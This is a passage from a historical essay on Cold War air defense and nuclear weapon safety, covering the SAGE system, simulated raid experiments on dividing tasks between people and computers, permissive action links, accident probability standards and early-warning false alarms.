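The 60-raid script then produced the kind of breakdown that Fitts and his colleagues had wanted experimenters to look for. In ten runs with six fighters, an average of 18.9 raids got through, almost a third of the total. The script had three waves of 20 raids. In the first, the aircraft came from all directions and turned, and an average of 6.9 raids got through. In the second, they came in groups, and an average of 2.3 got through. In the third, they flew straight in from all directions, and an average of 9.7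 got through.

Nearly half of the third wave got through, although its flight patterns were the simplest of any wave. When the laboratory ran the third wave by itself, 9.5 raids got through, so exhaustion from the earlier waves does not explain the result. The main difficulty may have been lack of time. The radar had a range of 125 miles, and a raid flying straight in at 800 knots covered the distance to the defended area in less than nine minutes.

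These runs show where the automatic system failed, but not whether human operators would have prevented the failure. Operators might have noticed that the computer was sending fighters too far out and held some back, or they might have lost track of 20 fast aircraft altogether. Testing human intervention would have been most informative on the script that defeated the computer.

### Objections to dividing tasks by a list

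The experiments help show what is wrong with assigning tasks from a list of human and machine strengths, even if every entry is correct. Fitts and colleagues anticipated the simplest objection, that machines change. They wrote that no machine could yet recognize objects as flexibly as a person, but that is no longer a safe reason to reserve a task for people.

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued that people and machines are complementary, and that comparing them item by item wrongly treats them as rivals for the same job. Cornfield illustrates his point. When a fighter missed, the pilot and controllers reported the miss, and the computer used their report to choose another weapon. Asking whether the people or the computer were better at the task would have been useless, since neither could do it alone.

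A list also leaves out how doing a task, or no longer doing it, affects a person. Fitts and his colleagues discussed this outside their list. A pilot who always uses the automatic pilot may lose the skill to fly by hand and be unable to take over in an emergency. They had also found control centers where new display boards hid the controller's work from his assistant. Each man could still do his own task, but the assistant no longer learned the controller's job by watching, and the government faced the cost of a special school.

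Finally, a fixed division of tasks suits only one level of work. With six fighters and 22 raids, an operator watching Cornfield would have had almost nothing to do, and with 60 raids he would have had far too much. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, a much later review, describes systems that move tasks between people and machines as the load changes. This is meant to keep a person's workload within a suitable range, because too little work can be as disastrous as too much. It improves on a fixed list but brings back the problem of the inattentive monitor, since somebody who receives a task in the middle of a raid needs to know what has been happening, and there may be no time to explain.

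### What the simulated raids left out

People made a large, measurable contribution in RAND's laboratory, where they had weeks to practice, quick feedback on their results and permission to reorganize their work. They made no visible difference in ARTFUL, where the program was already performing adequately. These findings are compatible because RAND's results concern how far a crew can improve, while ARTFUL's concern how much a crew adds to a program that is already performing adequately.

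The design of the Illinois scripts may also have partly determined the result. In the 1960 experiments, whose scripts included the one from ARTFUL, every target produced a strong radar signal with no background noise. This removed the need to detect faint signals and recognize patterns, the first two human advantages on the 1951 list. Every target was also a raid, so nobody had to work out whether a track was a lost airliner. The attackers followed a fixed script, which gave little opportunity to improvise against a new tactic.

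The simulation counted a target as shot down once a fighter came within five miles of it, and the computer then erased the target. Real fighters can miss, and reporting misses to ICON I had been one of the controllers' jobs. With five fighters and the heavy load, the computer issued an average of 68 assignments against 37 raids. Simulated fighters carried out each change of assignment at once, but real pilots might have misheard some of the orders or run short of fuel.

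These omissions made the test easiest for the computer where psychologists had expected people to be strongest. People might still have lost a more realistic comparison, because noise and jamming can lead an operator to see aircraft that are not there or miss those that are, and a program might be more consistent.

Both laboratories also kept their subjects busy. RAND's crews faced one raid after another, and Cornfield's battles lasted half an hour or less. An officer at a real warning station might sit through hundreds of quiet nights before an alarm sounded, and then have 15 minutes to respond. The closest evidence on how he would behave came from Mackworth's studies of bored men on watch, which suggested he might perform poorly.

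## SAGE: automating air defense in practice

While the Illinois laboratory was simulating air battles, the Air Force was spending billions of dollars on a real automated system. McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE*, a history written for the Air Defense Command from secret files, describes how the system came about. Between 1951 and 1953, officers, scientists and politicians argued about cost, what share of enemy bombers a defense could stop, and whether the money would be better spent on American bombers. McMullen records no one in those years objecting that people might lose control of the machine.

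### Cost, kill rates and the bomber force

At the end of 1950 the Air Force was building 75 radar stations, but critics claimed that these would stop only 5 to 30 percent of an attack. Project Charles, the study that MIT's president had requested before accepting a new laboratory, began in February 1951 under Loomis. He reported in August that his group could not point to any new invention comparable with radar. But the group was optimistic about digital computers and predicted that an automated system could cover one air division, a regional command, by the end of 1956.

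In 1952 some thirty scientists from inside and outside Lincoln Laboratory met for what became known as the Summer Study. They concluded that existing and planned defenses would destroy at best 20 percent of attacking bombers. They thought a new system might destroy 60 to 70 percent, given a concentrated effort and expected breakthroughs, but this was a forecast about equipment that nobody had built. They wanted a line of radars across northern Canada and fully automatic communications for controlling the defense. The group was hardly neutral. *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015) quotes one scientist who later admitted, "We all knew the conclusions we wanted to reach."

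General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told a House committee in March 1953 that a defense able to stop 25 percent of attackers was highly capable. He thought money spent beyond that point would do more good in the offensive force. He recalled a wartime commander telling him that steady losses of four percent would have ruined bomber crews' morale and stopped the air war.

That comparison came from a war in which the same crews flew repeatedly. At a loss rate of four percent per mission, a crew has only a 36 percent chance of surviving 25 missions. An attacker with nuclear bombs might need to fly only once. If 100 bombers set out with one bomb each, Vandenberg's defense would let 75 bombs through, and the Summer Study's would let through 30 to 40. The physicist Louis Ridenour had argued in 1946 that even if a defense shot down 90 percent of the bombers, the rest could wipe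 out whole cities. His argument counts against both Vandenberg's standard and the Summer Study's, since even the Summer Study's best system would have stopped only 60 to 70 percent.

Many generals preferred to destroy Soviet bombers on the ground. In November 1952 Brigadier General John Gerhart warned that the National Security Council might force the Air Force to spend billions on "defense gadgetry" at the expense of its striking power. Eisenhower had promised to cut spending, and his advisers were divided when he took office. Vice President Nixon and Secretary of State Dulles favored a larger defense effort, while the Treasury secretary, the budget director and the defense secretary opposed it. Both camps found support in the May 1953 report of a committee under Mervin Kelly of Bell Laboratories. In July a second committee called existing plans entirely inadequate and estimated that improving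 them would cost $18 to $25 billion over five years.

McMullen thinks news of a Soviet thermonuclear test in August ended the opposition. On October 6, 1953, the council approved a program of about $20 billion that included automatic data handling.

### Michigan or Lincoln

By then the Air Force had chosen between two designs. The University of Michigan's Air Defense Integrated System, based on a British display system, would have left control of the air battle with about 25 local direction centers that exchanged data electronically. Rozee writes that the project's director, Harry Goode, deliberately kept it close to the arrangements officers already knew. Lincoln Laboratory's Transition System called for concentrating control in fewer than ten centers and using a digital computer to combine reports from many radars.

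A center that covers a wide area can follow a bomber from one radar to the next and choose among more fighters, but if it fails, more of the country is left undefended. If 25 centers divided the country equally, losing one would leave 4 percent of it undefended. With nine centers, losing one would leave 11 percent undefended.

Rozee quotes the historian Paul Edwards as writing that officers used to human command found a machine issuing orders "at best suspicious, at worst anathema." That attitude is close to a fear of losing control, but the description is Edwards's, and the objections McMullen found in the officers' own letters were about timing. General Benjamin Chidlaw, who led the Air Defense Command, favored Michigan because he wanted a system ready in 1955 and thought Lincoln's was too far off. Some officers may also have distrusted the computer itself without saying so in writing.

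The choice belonged to the Air Research and Development Command. Generals had watched demonstrations at both Lincoln and Michigan without reaching a decision. On May 6, 1953, the command's head, Lieutenant General Earle Partridge, wrote to Chidlaw that the Air Force would proceed with Lincoln alone, "for reasons which will not be enumerated here". Rozee attributes the outcome largely to MIT's influence. Killian had told the secretary of the Air Force that MIT was ready to withdraw from air defense work, and IBM had promised Lincoln that it would give Michigan only limited help.

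A later technical study, *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), instead attributes the Air Force's choice to impressive results from Lincoln's test system on Cape Cod. This is doubtful because *The SAGE Air Defense System* (1986), a memoir by Jacobs, one of the engineers, dates the decision to May 1953 and the full operation of the Cape Cod system to September. Lincoln did have some evidence by May, since its computer had guided a live interception in April 1951. But IBM's manual for the SAGE computer, *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7* (1959), explains that engineers used the 1953 tests to find obvious problems and left statistics on capacity and accuracy to the 1954 version. The Air Force therefore made its choice before anyone had measured how well the system performed at full scale.

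The difference in the number of centers soon disappeared. The Air Force had rejected a plan for about 25 centers and ended up with nearly the same number, though each now depended on a central computer. In December 1953, after working out how much radar data one computer could accept, planners wanted 46 direction centers for the Lincoln system. Later plans reduced this to 32 and then 29, and Jacobs counts 23 sectors in the finished system of 1963.

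### One track through a direction center

In *A Data Processing System for Air Defense*, Everett, Zraket and Bennington describe one of these centers from the designers' point of view. More than a hundred officers and airmen worked there, most of them at consoles connected to the computer. The Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), a transcript of talks about SAGE, includes the script of an Air Force film that follows an imaginary hostile track, A-137.

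Several radars would detect an aircraft and send their reports over telephone lines. The computer placed the reports on a common map, calculated the aircraft's position and velocity, and redrew the screens every two and a half seconds. Operators in the surveillance room monitored the tracks and could ask for more information. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, they could also point a light gun at an aircraft on the screen and assign it an identification number.

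The surveillance operators pass A-137 to the identification room because nobody knows what it is. Flight plans arrive there by teletype, and the computer processes them to help the operators recognize friendly traffic. People decide how to identify the track, and in the film they declare it hostile.

When an alarm sounds in the weapons room, the Senior Director and Senior Weapons Director study the threat and give the track to a Weapons Director. The Weapons Director decides to send fighters and hands the interception to an Intercept Director. The computer supplies the status of weapons, the weather at air bases and predicted interception points. An officer has to commit the weapon in SAGE, whereas the program at Illinois chose it automatically.

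The computer then calculates the fighters' course. The Intercept Director supervises, but the pilot still flies the plane. At first, controllers passed the computer's instructions to pilots by voice radio, and later a data link sent them to a small display in the cockpit. Les Earnest, an engineer who worked on guidance, recalled that early versions of the program did not account for how wide a turn a fighter needed. In the film, the fighters lock on to the bombers and fire their rockets, and the computer guides them home.

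This division of labor made the system semi-automatic. The computer tracked aircraft and calculated courses without human approval of each result, while people identified aircraft and committed weapons. According to Everett and colleagues, people were kept in these jobs mainly because they could recognize certain patterns faster than the computers of the day and because the system needed their tactical judgment.

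However, the officers based that judgment on information the computer had selected. Each operator saw a display filtered for his job. The program could force an urgent display onto his screen, or reject an action he had entered and show him why. An officer could refuse to attack A-137, but if the track was wrong, he might need a pilot or a radar station to tell him so. Like Wiener's owner, he could have a working switch but not know when to use it.

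Because the whole sector depended on the computer, each center had two. The active machine sent its changes to the standby several times a minute, and the standby could take over within seconds. Both ran the same air defense program, so the second computer protected the sector against a failed vacuum tube but not against a mistake in the programming. At the Computer Museum History Center, Edwards put the downtime at one to ten hours a year. The programmer James Wong had heard that the system was 98 percent reliable, which would mean about 175 hours of downtime a year if both figures measured the same thing.

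### Bomarc and the bad telephone line

SAGE also controlled Bomarc, a long-range antiaircraft missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. Bomarc had no pilot who could look at the target and turn back, so approval before launch mattered more. Earnest said that SAGE could never launch a Bomarc by itself. A Weapons Director had to designate the target and hand it to an Intercept Director, who launched the missile. Edwards added that the designers had considered launching missiles without human involvement.

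Earnest's group found two faults that bypassed these officers. Crews could switch a missile site to a test mode and send it simulated firing commands. If somebody then switched the site back to normal operation without resetting each missile, all of them would rise and fire. Boeing, which built the missile, quickly fixed this.

The other fault was in a safety device that switched each launch site to a spare telephone line if its main line failed. If the spare line was also bad, the device amplified that line's noise into a random stream of bits. One of Earnest's colleagues calculated that this stream would produce a firing command in a little over two minutes.

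The figure is plausible for a short command. A random stream needs on average about 2ᵏ bits to produce a particular pattern of *k* bits. SAGE's data lines carried 1,300 bits a second, and at that rate a 17-bit pattern would appear after roughly

2¹⁷ ÷ 1,300 ≈ 101 seconds

A launch also required commands for direction, speed and altitude within a limited time. Without all three, a missile would rise into firing position and then abort. To illustrate with invented odds, suppose each command had a 1 in 100 chance of arriving in time. Only one firing command in a million would have all three, and if a firing command came every two minutes, the average wait for a complete set would be nearly four years.

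Earnest reported this danger in an analysis called "Inadvertent Erection of the IM-99A" (the missile's official designation). Two weeks later, he said, it happened in suburban Washington. The engineers then made the device shut down when the second line was bad. Earnest told this story some forty years later, but the technical lesson doesn't depend on his memory of the dates. The two-officer rule governed commands sent from the direction center, so it couldn't stop noise that entered the line after them.

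### The Army refuses to take orders from SAGE

In December 1955 the joint command for continental air defense, now led by Partridge, began planning for SAGE to control the Army's antiaircraft guns and Nike missiles. Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen, who commanded them, was willing to receive information from SAGE but not orders. He objected that SAGE would assign targets to individual batteries "to the complete exclusion of antiaircraft control of its own weapons". He expected an enemy to jam SAGE's radars or disrupt its communications, and he argued that his missiles should have the greatest freedom of action because they could switch targets quickly.

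This is the closest McMullen's history comes to an argument about loss of control. Mickelsen worried that Army officers would lose control to an Air Force system, but he did not suggest that the computer would escape the people running it. He also had an interest in protecting Missile Master, the control system the Army wanted for itself, which SAGE might make unnecessary. The Air Force had a reason to want central control, because its fighter crews believed that Army gunners shot at anything in the air.

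Mickelsen had nevertheless found a real difficulty with central control, which needs a rule for what an antiaircraft battery should do when it receives no orders from the center. A bomber crew under positive control can turn back if it receives no orders, but a battery may have an enemy bomber overhead. If it waits, it may lose the city it is defending, and if it fires without good information, it may destroy a friendly plane.

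Defense Secretary Charles Wilson decided in June 1956 that SAGE would have complete control of all air defense weapons, and that the Army could keep its Missile Master system to relay SAGE's commands to the batteries. Engineers then had to connect SAGE, which sent 1,300 bits a second, to Missile Master, which used 750. By the end of 1957 they had not begun testing the two together, because no Missile Master was working yet.

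### Building before testing

In late November 1954, staff officers at the Air Defense Command received a draft plan for installing SAGE across the country. Major General Kenneth Bergquist noted that their replies were generally pessimistic. The officers doubted that IBM would deliver the computers on time, that telephone circuits would be available, or that Congress would pay. Essential equipment for processing radar data did not yet exist. Some suggested completing the first five subsectors and one higher command center, then testing them for a reasonable period before building the rest.

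The command rejected the proposal because it would take too long. Its final plan of March 1955 scheduled the first center for March 1957 and the last for November 1960. In *Command and Control Planning*, a sequel to his history, McMullen calls automation "an infant science at the time".

The idea returned in 1956. According to a declassified history in the National Security Archive collection, there had been a feeling that money was no object until that year, when firm contracts showed how expensive the air defense projects would be. In June, Lincoln Laboratory admitted that it was almost a year behind on the main computer program. Air Force headquarters then asked for what became Schedule 5, which would keep computer production to a minimum until the first three centers were operating successfully at full capacity. Partridge demanded the faster Schedule 4 and threatened to go to the Joint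 Chiefs of Staff. Lincoln, IBM and Burroughs, which made the radar data equipment, supported him. All three had contracts for the work. RAND would accept either schedule, and Western Electric preferred the slower one.

| Schedule | First direction center | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| March 1955 plan | March 1957 | November 1960 |
| Schedule 4, approved December 1956 | July 1958 | March 1962 |
| Schedule 5, rejected | July 1958 | Mid-1963 |
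| Schedule 6, approved January 1957 | July 1958 | September 1962 |
| Schedule 7, approved November 1957 | July 1958 | September 1963 |
| Schedule 7 (Improved), June 1958 | Operational June 26, 1958 | July 1963 |

Partridge won the argument in December 1956, but the Air Force slowed the program within weeks. By November 1957, the program was expected to finish later than the date in the cautious plan he had opposed. The cautious plan might have slipped too, since a freeze on military construction caused part of the delay. Even so, hurrying saved much less time than its supporters had expected.

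Partridge argued for speed because he thought even an inferior SAGE would be a vast improvement on the manual system, and nobody knew when an attack might come. The argument for waiting was that a fault in the first installation might be repeated in all the others, and something like this happened. The computers as planned had too little memory and could follow only about 100 aircraft at once, instead of the 400 in the specification. The Air Force had to plan to replace the memory in machines already built.

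The first center, at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, became in effect the test site. Wong remembered people asking whether anyone could test new hardware, new software and new procedures at the same time, and nobody had an answer. About 70 programmers worked on the installation. The second center needed 40 and later ones only 15, so the teams were clearly learning, but they were learning while the factories produced more computers.

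### Sky Shield

Air defense exercises were the closest substitute for an attack. The United States and Canada held three large ones, called Sky Shield, in which they grounded civil aircraft while American bombers played the attackers. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *This Is Only a Test*, the exercises lasted six hours in September 1960, twelve in October 1961 and five and a half in September 1962.

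The authorities did not release the results of the 1961 exercise at the time. According to the 142nd Wing's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*, later disclosures indicated that the defenders intercepted about 25 percent of the bombers. That rate would have satisfied Vandenberg but was far below the 60 to 70 percent the Summer Study had hoped for. The study had estimated that the old defenses could reach 20 percent.

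The 25 percent figure measures a whole network of radars, fighters, ships and people, not SAGE alone. Jacobs dates SAGE's full deployment to 1963. The 142nd Wing does not explain how the judges counted an interception. Grounding civil traffic made the defenders' job easier, because it removed much of the work of telling airliners from bombers, and crews could infer from the scale of the grounding when to expect a raid. But the attackers knew American defenses better than Soviet crews would have.

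*Operation Sky Shield* (Johnson, 2025) describes how the exercises revealed weaknesses in the Strategic Air Command's high-altitude tactics. The command responded by sending bombers in singly at low altitude, using passive radar jamming, and canceling planned high-altitude designs. These changes are compatible with a 25 percent interception rate, which would alarm a bomber commander even though it left most targets exposed. They also suggest that an enemy could have adapted in the same way, which the fixed scripts of the RAND crew experiments did not allow for.

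Earnest thought SAGE's fatal weakness was its vulnerability to jamming. In his first week at Lincoln Laboratory, he asked a radar specialist what the system did when an enemy jammed it, and the man answered, "Well, we shut down." Engineers later tried to improve this, but Earnest thought they had little success. Edwards thought the system probably would not have worked in a war and said that people had fudged many of its tests, though he gave no examples in his talk. Both men were critics speaking long afterward, but Mickelsen had given the same warning about jamming in 1955, three years before the first center opened.

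Running SAGE every day for more than twenty years revealed faults and costs that a laboratory could easily miss. For example, two contractors built the transmitter and receiver for the same data link with opposite bit orders, because nobody had specified which bit came first. Daily operation could not show how officers would choose targets during a real bomber attack, or how long the system would keep working under one. MIT had recommended burying the computers, but the Air Force put them in concrete buildings above ground. According to Earnest, many of these buildings were on Strategic Air Command bases that an enemy would probably have attacked first.

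## Nuclear risk studies, locks and false alarms

While SAGE's engineers traced stray firing commands on telephone lines, other engineers asked how a nuclear weapon might explode by mistake. In the late 1940s, crews kept a bomb's nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon until the bomber was on its way to the target, so a fire on the ground might set off the ordinary explosives but could not cause a nuclear explosion.

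Designers gave up this separation in the mid-1950s and sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon. *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a report by Sandia Corporation, which engineered the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, says that the new weapons were more efficient and needed little maintenance, and that the services could keep a significant part of the stockpile ready for use within minutes. Safety now depended on the design of the arming circuits and on the people who had access to them.

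### Accidents and unauthorized acts

In the RAND research memorandum *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (RM-2251, 1958), the sociologist Fred Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves. He also wanted more use of environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from firing until it has been through the conditions of real use. The Ronald Reagan Library released the memorandum with passages removed.

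The title separates accidents, in which nobody intends the weapon to explode, from unauthorized acts, in which somebody does intend it but has no order. They need different remedies because a safety switch that prevents an accident might not stop a determined technician from finding a way around it. Sandia Corporation made the same division three years later. It thought that spontaneous equipment failure was by far the least likely cause and that human behavior was the least understood. Its engineers pointed out that the services had printed hundreds of copies of a manual with complete circuit diagrams for one bomb, although factories were to make only 100 of the bombs. The diagrams would help anyone who wanted to bypass the safety devices, and crews no longer needed the diagrams because they now replaced whole components instead of repairing them.

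In a recollection reprinted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), Iklé wrote that deterrence "cannot prevent an accident or dissuade a madman", and that before 1957 a single airman could sometimes have set off a weapon. He proposed putting every critical control in the hands of at least two people and fitting weapons and missiles with locks that open only with a code.

Low odds for each event were little comfort when there were so many events. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, quotes the economist Oskar Morgenstern, a Pentagon adviser, who thought that "the laws of probability virtually guarantee such an accident". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of exploding each time somebody moves or services it. If the country has 10,000 weapons and crews handle each one 20 times a year, there are 200,000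 such occasions. The chance of at least one explosion is then

1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18 percent a year

and about 86 percent over ten years. Nobody could do even this much for unauthorized acts, because nobody knew how often a person with access to a weapon might try to use it.

### How each safeguard works

Four safeguards came into use between the late 1950s and the early 1960s, and each deals with a different failure.

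| Safeguard | Rule or mechanism | Failure it stops | Failure it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sensor | The weapon arms only after it detects, for example, the acceleration of a launch | Fire, rough handling or a wrong cable on the ground | A crew that launches without orders |
| Two-person rule | Nobody may be alone with a weapon | One careless, disturbed or disloyal person | Two people who agree, or whom the same report misleads |
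| Permissive action link | A coded lock blocks the arming circuit | Use by anyone who holds the weapon but not the code | A mistaken order from someone who has the code |
| Positive control | Bombers attack only on an explicit order | An attack because a recall message failed to arrive | A mistaken order, or a missile already in flight |

Environmental sensors distinguish a flight to a target from storage or transport by its physical conditions. Designers could use the motion of flight to drive a small generator, so that a weapon on the ground lacked the power to arm itself. They could also require signals to arrive in a fixed order. In some weapons, a battery supplied 28 volts, which the circuit had to convert to a much higher voltage to fire the detonators, so a simple short circuit would not be enough to set them off.

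The two-person rule is harder to assess because its value depends on how independent the two people are. If 1 person in 10,000 would misuse a weapon and the services choose pairs at random, only about 1 pair in 100 million would consist of two such people. But one person might persuade or threaten the other, and both might believe the same false report of an attack. Sandia Corporation listed unauthorized use of a weapon by a crew with faulty local information as a separate danger.

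The physicist Harold Agnew thought a coded switch would solve many of the custody problems in NATO, where European members' forces were equipped with American weapons. He brought an early version to a closed hearing of the congressional committee on atomic energy. Two custodians connected a decoder to the weapon by cable and entered a four-digit code. Each custodian knew only two of the digits. The switch then took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock.

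A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes. If each guess took 30 seconds and nothing limited the number of guesses, a thief would need about 42 hours on average to find the right one. A custodian who already knew two digits would have only 100 codes to try, which would take about 25 minutes on average. The lock therefore protected much better against an outsider than against a custodian, and the two-person rule was still necessary.

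President Kennedy halted the dispersal of weapons to NATO allies after reading the committee's report, and Sandia began a crash program to develop the locks. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a presidential memorandum of June 1962 on permissive links for the weapons in NATO. The devices were first called "Prescribed Action Links", but officials chose the milder word "permissive", hoping to make them more acceptable to the military.

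Iklé later wrote that General Curtis LeMay had ordered the Air Force to carry out all of his recommendations. That may be true of the two-person rule, but it can hardly be true of the locks, because in October 1961 Sandia Corporation was still asking the government to seriously consider coded controls for weapons on alert.

Eisenhower approved positive control in 1958, according to the National Security Archive. Under this policy, bombers could take off on a warning and circle at set points in the Arctic while waiting for an order to attack or return. Coded locks also require a message before anyone can use a weapon, and many commanders disliked them for this reason.

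### The cost in minutes

Commanders wanted a weapon always to work when they had an order to use it and never to work otherwise, but these aims compete. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and the heads of the services and of the Strategic Air Command opposed the locks. A switch that took two and a half minutes to open would use up a sixth of a 15-minute warning.

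Sandia Corporation rejected the idea that safety always reduces readiness, and its engineers argued that a safer weapon might make it tolerable to keep more weapons ready. The delay caused by locks also depended partly on their design. Later locks had a controller in the cockpit, so a crew could enter the code after takeoff.

The objection about communications was stronger. A crew with a locked weapon needs a code as well as an order, and an enemy who destroys headquarters or jams the radio may block both. The Sandia engineers who recommended coded controls warned that an enemy might find a way to use them to disable a large part of the American force. An official Air Force history published by the US Department of Defense reports that Washington had inadequate facilities for displaying information and consulting. This could have dangerously delayed the president's decision, and damaged communications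 could have left the forces without direction once a war began.

Locks also complicated the advance authority that Eisenhower had given some commanders. The President and the Bomb lists a draft "Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" from February 1957, before Iklé's memorandum. A general with advance authority but no code cannot do what the president has authorized. If he also has the code, the lock no longer guards against his own mistakes, although it still restrains everyone below him. A government therefore has to decide who may use the weapons before it decides who should hold the codes, and a better lock does not help with the first decision.

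An installed lock gives no protection if everyone knows the code. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman missile launch officer in the 1970s. In an account reproduced in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, he says that the Strategic Air Command had set the locks to all zeros, and that crews following the launch checklist had to confirm that no other digits had been dialed in. He thought the command worried less about unauthorized launches than about locks delaying a real launch order. The Air Force has denied that the missiles ever used such a code.

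### How many accidental explosions are acceptable?

Engineers could not design a safe weapon without knowing how safe was safe enough. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) tried to provide a number. It is often called the Sandia study because the project, a military agency, had its field command at Sandia Base in New Mexico. The study found that the requirements for various new weapons were inconsistent and usually covered only random component failures. It described this as unrealistic, arguing that human error was a much larger danger.

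He took his standard from a 1955 Army study. Army analysts had listed the major American disasters of the previous 50 years, such as floods and earthquakes, and matched each to a nuclear explosion that would cause similar deaths or property damage. They then calculated how often disasters of each size occurred. Since the nation had survived these disasters, the Army inferred that it could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate. It proposed this rate for wartime and about a tenth of it for peacetime.

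The table gives the peacetime rates. A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons. The chance of no explosion in ten years is e^(−10*r*), where *r* is the yearly rate.

| Yield of weapon | Acceptable explosions a year | Average interval | Chance of none in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 99.99% |
| 1–10 megatons | 0.00005 | 20,000 years | 99.95% |
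| 100–1,000 kilotons | 0.0003 | 3,300 years | 99.7% |
| 10–100 kilotons | 0.002 | 500 years | 98.0% |
| 1–10 kilotons | 0.008 | 125 years | 92.3% |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 0.05 | 20 years | 60.7% |

The rates look less cautious when added together, because they come to about 0.06 accidental nuclear explosions a year, or one every 17 years, with a 45 percent chance of at least one in a decade. The author thought the rate for the smallest weapons was too high and recommended a lower one.

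To turn a national rate into a requirement for one weapon, he multiplied it by the weapon's years in the stockpile and divided by the number of weapons of that size:

*P* = *r* × *L* ÷ *N*

He assumed that a weapon would last ten years. For a hypothetical stockpile of 1,000 weapons of 10 to 100 kilotons, this gives 0.002 × 10 ÷ 1,000, or a 1 in 50,000 chance that a given weapon would ever explode by accident. His actual design goal was much stricter, a chance of less than 1 in 10 million from all causes over a weapon's life. He said designers should aim for a tenth of that from component failure alone, a share he based partly on "educated guesses" about human error.

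The limits were looser for weapons that would be useless to the military if they had to meet the goal. A large weapon in ordinary storage still had to meet the limit of 1 in 10 million, but one ready for use had to meet only 1 in 50,000, a risk 200 times as great. The author justified this by the need to be able to retaliate and by assuming that only a tenth of the stockpile would be ready at any time. He warned that new ways of operating could make this assumption wrong. If half the stockpile were ready, for example, the expected number of accidents among ready weapons would be five times as high.

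Hellman reconstructed the calculation more than fifty years later. A weapon with ten times the yield destroys an area about 4.6 times as large (10^(2/3)), so the acceptable rate should fall by the same factor from one row to the next. The published rates follow this pattern only roughly, and Hellman thought the arithmetic was somewhat careless. He then assumed that the Army wanted expected deaths from accidental explosions to match those from natural disasters, about 500 a year. On that assumption, a weapon allowed to explode accidentally once in 100,000 years would have to kill 50 million people, nearly a third of the population at the time, which Hellman called a ridiculous figure.

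On this point Hellman criticized the Army too harshly. He used the peacetime rate, which was only a tenth of the rate for natural disasters, so the implied toll is about 5 million. That is still high for one bomb, but conceivable for the largest bombs over a big city. He also admitted that his assumption about expected deaths does not appear in the 1957 study.

Hellman's objection to the ten-year period is better. The author chose ten years because he expected a weapon to last that long, but a country that keeps replacing its weapons is exposed for much longer. Hellman also applied the standard to nuclear war itself. If a war would kill 100 million Americans, a rule of 500 expected deaths a year allows a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year. Most people he asked guessed that deterrence would last about 100 years before it failed, which implies a risk 2,000 times that limit.

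The most serious omission from the study's table is the risk that an accident could start a war. The author listed mistaken American retaliation as a possible consequence, because people might find it hard to tell an accident from an enemy attack, but his table assumes that only one weapon explodes. Suppose an accidental explosion would kill 20,000 people directly and have a 1 in 100 chance of starting a war that killed 100 million. The risk of war adds 1 million expected deaths, 50 times as many as the explosion itself. Nobody could calculate the real chance, but a study that left it out could easily miss most of the danger. RAND's *The Aftermath of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage* examined this problem, including the possibility that an enemy might disguise an attack as an American accident.

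Weapon designers had a more practical objection: nobody could verify such small probabilities. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of failure is below 1 in 10 million, an engineer would need about 30 million trials without a failure. In a 1959 memorandum, the heads of the three weapons laboratories argued that it was senseless to formally require a number when nobody could prove that a design met it. They preferred a goal that engineers would check by calculation. Engineers can use such a calculation to compare two designs, but it covers only the failures somebody has thought of.

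### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

In 1957 the Air Force asked for a radar network that would detect Soviet missiles with 100 percent reliability and ignore meteors and atmospheric disturbances, but the specification did not mention the moon. The first station of this Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), at Thule in Greenland, began initial operation on October 1, 1960. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, written for the Air Defense Command, the rising moon set off a level-five alarm, then the highest level, four days later at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs.

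The station's antennas sent out two flat, fan-shaped beams, one above the other, and the computer estimated the path of anything that crossed them. The radar could follow objects about 2,500 nautical miles away, and an echo from that distance returns in about 0.03 seconds. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent many more pulses, so the moon's echo can look like a reply to a recent pulse from something much closer.

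The computer reported an object in the lower beam and, 20 minutes later, in the upper one. It did not predict where any missile would land, as it should have for a real attack. NORAD's staff noticed this and treated the alarm as false. The slow climb was also suspicious, because a missile detected with the system's minimum warning of 15 minutes would have landed before the object reached the upper beam. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* adds that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack less plausible but was not information that any computer at Thule had.

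Thule also lacked a tracking radar, which might have helped. The original plan included such radars to reduce false alarms and calculate where missiles would land, but the Air Force had left them out of the first phase at Thule to save money. Construction crews did not finish one there until July 1961.

Engineers stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer, but other false alarms followed. Test equipment and vehicles driving near the antennas caused some of them, which the staff recognized fairly easily because they appeared in only one beam. Satellites then caused alarms in both beams until engineers installed another correction in July 1961. Wiener's later remark about failsafe devices applies to these corrections, since each dealt only with a cause that people had already discovered.

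### Dead lines to Colorado Springs, November 1961

The alarm of November 24, 1961, was harder to interpret because the equipment showed a loss of contact instead of an approaching missile. Fryklund (1962) described it in *4-Minute Nightmare*, published in the *Washington Star* the following April. At five in the morning, lights at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha indicated a problem with the early-warning radars, which an enemy might well destroy first. Officers tried to call Colorado Springs, but the lines were dead.

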